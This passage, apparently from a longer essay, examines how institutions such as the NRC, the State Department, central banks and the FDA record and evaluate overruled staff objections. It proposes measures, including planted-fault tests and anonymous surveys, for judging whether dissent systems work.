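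The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has one of the most formal dissent systems in government. Employees can file a "non-concurrence" against a draft document or a "differing professional opinion" against an established position. A panel examines each differing opinion, and a senior manager decides the case.

NRC (2014) counted 28 differing opinions since 2004, 24 of which had led to a decision. This is a tiny share of an agency's work that includes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. The numbers are also erratic, according to the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018):

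| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018, to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differing professional opinions | 3 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Non-concurrences | 12 | 13 | 22 | 16 | 4 |

The rise from 1 differing opinion in 2015 to 11 in 2017 could mean that decisions got worse, staff became braver, or a few disputes each produced several filings. Harrison, who reviewed the system for the NRC in 2018, concluded that the numbers can rise or fall "for good or bad reasons" and don't measure effectiveness. Senior staff told Harrison that the agency would keep the system even if it never changed a decision, because they valued giving people a formal hearing.

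The agency came closer to auditing its overruled objections in 2002. For *Review of the NRC's Differing Professional Views and Opinions Program* (Fitzgerald, Boger and colleagues, 2002), a panel of managers and a union representative reread all 47 cases filed since 1994, with members recusing themselves from cases they had worked on. They judged that 13 of the individuals or groups who filed them deserved recognition for their contribution. Six had already received it. Of the other seven, the panel proposed awards for two, whose objections had "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions".

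So more than a quarter of the dissents had some recognised value, which is more than a manager who saw only the disputes might expect. But most of the judges were the agency's own managers, and they were looking for good contributions. They did not assess how many of the overruled objections had since proved right. An earlier audit had criticised the agency for having no system to track cases, and the panel recommended ending these periodic reviews.

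Nobody else seems to have done much better. Harrison's comparison of NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the FDA's drug centre found that all three used only staff surveys to measure how well their dissent systems performed.

Surveys of dissenters can give very different results. Of the 12 people who had filed differing opinions and still worked at the NRC in 2014, nine answered a questionnaire. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the decision. But the questionnaire excluded anyone who had left in frustration. A few months earlier, Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) had described a survey in which three-quarters of participants reported poor performance reviews after raising objections, and only 32% said managers had fully considered their views. The agency's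 inspector general confirmed several of the claims about poor reviews.

In March 2026 the NRC changed the system again. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff will now rank each case by its importance to safety, and that the target for deciding a differing opinion has dropped from 135 business days to 11–21. In two trials with non-concurrences, the agency took an average of 7.5 days. A quick answer is more likely to arrive while it can still affect the decision, but speed doesn't show that the answer is right. Comparisons of the agency's record before and after 2026 will also have to account for the new rules.

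### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats have had a formal way to object to foreign policy since 1971. According to The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*, the secretary of state must read and answer every message within 90 days. Few objections should therefore be ignored, although an answer on day 90 may come long after the decision.

Use of the channel has varied with the political climate. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, written during Ronald Reagan's presidency, counts 123 dissents since 1971. It reports 28 in 1977, when Jimmy Carter's administration encouraged use of the channel, but only five in one year under Reagan, when many officers said they were afraid to use it. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) gives the 1977 figure as 33, so the count is uncertain.

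The number of dissents mainly measures how safe and worthwhile diplomats thought it was to object. A count about six times as high under Carter in 1977 as under Reagan therefore does not show that Carter's foreign policy was that much worse. The Foreign Service Journal observes that strong dissents may not have changed policy at the time but did influence how leaders thought about the same problem years later. This judgment comes from people who know the service well, but it is not accompanied by a count of how many dissents proved right.

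Historians could now attempt one for the early years. In 2018 the department declassified many of the messages and replies that were at least 35 years old. They could list what each message predicted, hide the outcomes from a group of judges, and ask them which predictions were specific enough to score. Historians would have to wait decades to do the same for current policy.

### Dissenting votes at central banks

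The committees that set interest rates at the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England publish how each member voted. Dissenting members share the power to decide, so they are not challengers. But the committees meet about eight times a year and inflation figures come out every month, so a record of dissents and outcomes builds up much faster than it does for decisions about wars or nuclear reactors.

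The economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen found in 2004 that split votes on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee helped to forecast later changes in interest rates. If a minority voted for a higher rate, the committee was more likely to raise it later.

That shows that the majority tended to move towards the minority, but it doesn't show that the minority was right. Both may have responded to the same news, with the minority a little quicker. It's also hard to judge who was right from inflation, because a different interest rate would have led to different inflation. And six votes by the same member for the same reason are closer to one objection than to six.

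### FDA leaders who overruled their reviewers

FDA reviewers recommended rejecting Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. In June 2023 Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA centre that reviews gene therapies, overruled them and approved it for some young children. A year later he overruled reviewers again and extended the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk, even though the main trial had missed its primary goal. In 2025 two teenage patients who couldn't walk died of liver failure after the treatment, and that November the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk.

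The reviewers' main objection was that the evidence didn't show that the treatment worked. The deaths don't settle that question, so it would be a mistake to record this as a victory for the reviewers. A record with a separate line for the predicted failure would show that the decision led to serious harm and that a trial was still needed to resolve the main objection.

Sometimes the trial that would test an overruled objection never finishes. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm despite objections from its own statisticians, on condition that the manufacturer, Biogen, run another trial to confirm the benefit. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 and ended that trial, which would have been the most direct test of the objections.

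These cases show how leaders handled a few prominent disputes, but they can't be used to estimate how often FDA leaders are wrong to overrule reviewers, because famous cases aren't a fair sample. Rejections are even harder to judge, because when a leader rejects a drug that reviewers wanted to approve, patients who might have benefited never find out.

### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

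Slow outcomes can make a poor decider look good. Suppose only a third of flaws come to light in the first year. Birch's record would then show 3 flaws in 36 overruled decisions, the same as Alder's final figure. The remedy is to compare decisions of the same age. After one year, Birch's unchallenged decisions would show about 3 flaws out of 152, or 2%, so its overruled decisions would still look more than four times as risky. Decisions that haven't reached their check date should be listed as "not yet known" rather than counted as sound.

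For cancelled projects, the best evidence comes from the test the challenger named in the objection. If a cheap test confirms the fault, the organisation can record that the objection was right without building anything. It can also run a small pilot, or watch a competitor that went ahead with a similar plan. For cheap, reversible decisions where the decider is undecided, the organisation could toss a coin to choose and compare the results, but not where people could get hurt.

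Many objections end in a compromise. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how staff objected when the NRC let a reactor at Palo Verde in Arizona keep running after one of its two emergency diesel generators exploded. The licence allowed 10 days with one generator, but the agency had approved up to 62. A review panel upheld several of the dissenters' criticisms, and Lochbaum subtitles the story "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong". A record that allowed only "accepted" or "overruled" would leave out most of these details.

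It is better to split an objection with several claims and record what happened to each one. The organisation should also note any change it made to the plan. If a company adds a backup generator after an objection about blackouts and no blackout follows, the challenger wasn't necessarily wrong to worry. If there is a blackout and the generator works, the objection was useful even though the project succeeded.

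### When people fear that others will read the record

Recording objections can discourage people from raising them. Diplomats know their messages may leak, as two did over Syria policy and President Trump's first travel ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017). Deciders also have reasons to worry, because a frank answer to an objection can look terrible after a failure.

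Outsiders still need some access to overruled objections if they are to judge the institution. In September 2026 two senior members of Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, asked the NRC for every formal dissent on its current overhaul of its rules, and for management's replies. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), covers 27 sets of new rules. They were right to ask for both, because Congress could learn very little from an objection without the reply. But employees who expect their next dissent to reach Congress may write it for that audience, or not write it at all.

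Removing names doesn't always keep dissenters anonymous. The NRC blacked out survey results in a 2018 study of reprisals because so few employees had filed dissents that readers might work out who had said what. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, obtained an uncensored page and argued that it identified nobody. The page also showed that every answer in the 2016 survey was 0% or 100%, so there may have been only one respondent.

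A reasonable compromise is to publish totals and short summaries every year and let an outside auditor read everything. The NRC already publishes summaries of its decisions on differing opinions, and it releases key documents if the person who filed asks. But with one staff paper on reactor oversight, it kept both a non-concurrence and the reply private. An auditor that can't publish the evidence should at least be able to say publicly that it disagrees, as METR can with Anthropic's redactions.

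### Gaming the numbers

Once managers know they will be judged by the record, some will try to improve the figures without improving the decisions. Suppose Birch's proposers get friends to file 24 trivial objections to sound proposals that nobody had challenged, and Birch correctly overrules them all. The share of its overruled objections that were right falls from 25% to 15%, though Birch still decides the other objections at random.

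An institution can lower its overruling rate by making token concessions. If Birch instead receives 24 additional objections that only ask for changes to a document's wording, and accepts them all, it will have overruled 36 of 72 objections, and its rate will drop from 75% to 50%. The same nine bad projects will still go ahead.

The main defence is to count only serious objections, meaning those that would change the decision if true. Someone outside the proposer's team should apply that definition before the proposer replies. Otherwise the proposer can call a damaging objection trivial after failing to answer it. The auditor should also reread a sample of the accepted objections and check whether the change fixed the fault the challenger described.

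Managers can also manipulate the number of objections. Welch and Stubben report that some managers who dislike a high number of reports have changed the hotline's phone number, ignored reports or retaliated against the people who made them. A challenger, in turn, may file vague objections to everything so that it can point to one after any failure. Requiring the challenger to give a predicted failure and a probability with each objection makes this harder, because a challenger who predicts forty disasters at 50% each and sees only two happen will have a poor record.

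It is safest not to tie anyone's bonus directly to these figures. People will then have less to gain from distorting them.

### What silence can mean

An institution may record few objections because it makes good decisions, or because its staff settle disagreements informally, which the NRC says happens in the vast majority of cases. Staff may also not know that the channel exists, think it useless or fear the consequences of using it. When the NRC surveyed its workforce, 15% said they would be unwilling to file a differing opinion. In response to another question, 18% worried that filing one could affect their careers and 46% were unsure. Lochbaum quotes a 2015 survey in which 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone who had received a negative reaction in the past year.

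The planted faults described in "Testing whether the challenger finds real faults" can also help estimate how many flaws a quiet challenger has missed. Suppose Alder makes another 200 decisions and its challenger objects to only 10, of which 3 objections prove right. The year before, the challenger made 48 objections and was right 12 times. To find out why the number of objections fell, Alder gives the challenger 20 copies of proposals with planted faults.

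| | The challenger finds 12 of 20 | The challenger finds 3 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated hit rate | 60% | 15% |
| Estimated flawed proposals among the 200 | 3 ÷ 0.60 = 5 | 3 ÷ 0.15 = 20 |
| Likely explanation | The proposals have improved | The challenger has gone quiet |

If the challenger found 12 of the 20 planted faults, a hit rate of 60%, the three real faults it found suggest about five in total, down from 20 the year before. If it found only 3 of the planted faults, a hit rate of 15%, the same three real faults suggest there are still 20 and the challenger is missing most of them. Both estimates are rough because they rest on so few faults, and they assume the planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones. Even so, a difference as large as 12 versus 3 out of 20 would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

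This method tests only the appointed challenger, so it won't detect an engineer who keeps quiet in meetings. To learn about doubts that other people don't voice, the organisation needs an anonymous survey. The most useful question is probably a factual one, such as "In the past year, did you have a serious doubt about a decision that you did not raise?" Asking whether the culture is open mostly measures people's general mood.

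### Five measures to use together

No single figure can do the job, but five together can narrow down what is wrong:

| Measure | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|
| Share of serious objections with no reasoned answer before the decision | The procedure isn't working |
| Share of overruled objections that proved right, beside the flaw rate of unchallenged decisions of the same age | The decider rejects good objections |
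| Share of accepted objections that a test or later evidence confirmed | The decider gives way too easily |
| Share of planted faults that the challenger found | The challenger is weak or has gone quiet |
| Share of staff who kept a serious doubt to themselves | People are afraid to object or see no point in it |

The first figure to check is how many objections the decider ignored, because the others mean little if objections go unanswered. If nearly all objections get an answer, the planted faults and the survey come next. A low number of objections is reassuring only when the challenger still finds its usual share of planted faults and few employees report keeping doubts to themselves. If the challenger does well but many employees are holding back, the organisation should look for the dissenters it isn't hearing.

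The two measures of the decider's judgment should be read together. At Birch, overruled objections prove right as often as accepted ones, so its deciders aren't telling good objections from bad. They might need more time, better evidence or a chair less attached to the plan. If overruled objections almost never prove right but tests confirm few of the accepted ones, an institution is probably cancelling too many sound projects.

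An organisation should report the raw numbers next to every percentage and combine several years before drawing firm conclusions about a decider. It will usually learn more from comparing itself with its own past than with another institution, which may define a serious objection differently or have a weaker challenger. If an overruled objection correctly predicted a severe failure, the organisation should investigate that decision straight away, even if the totals look good.
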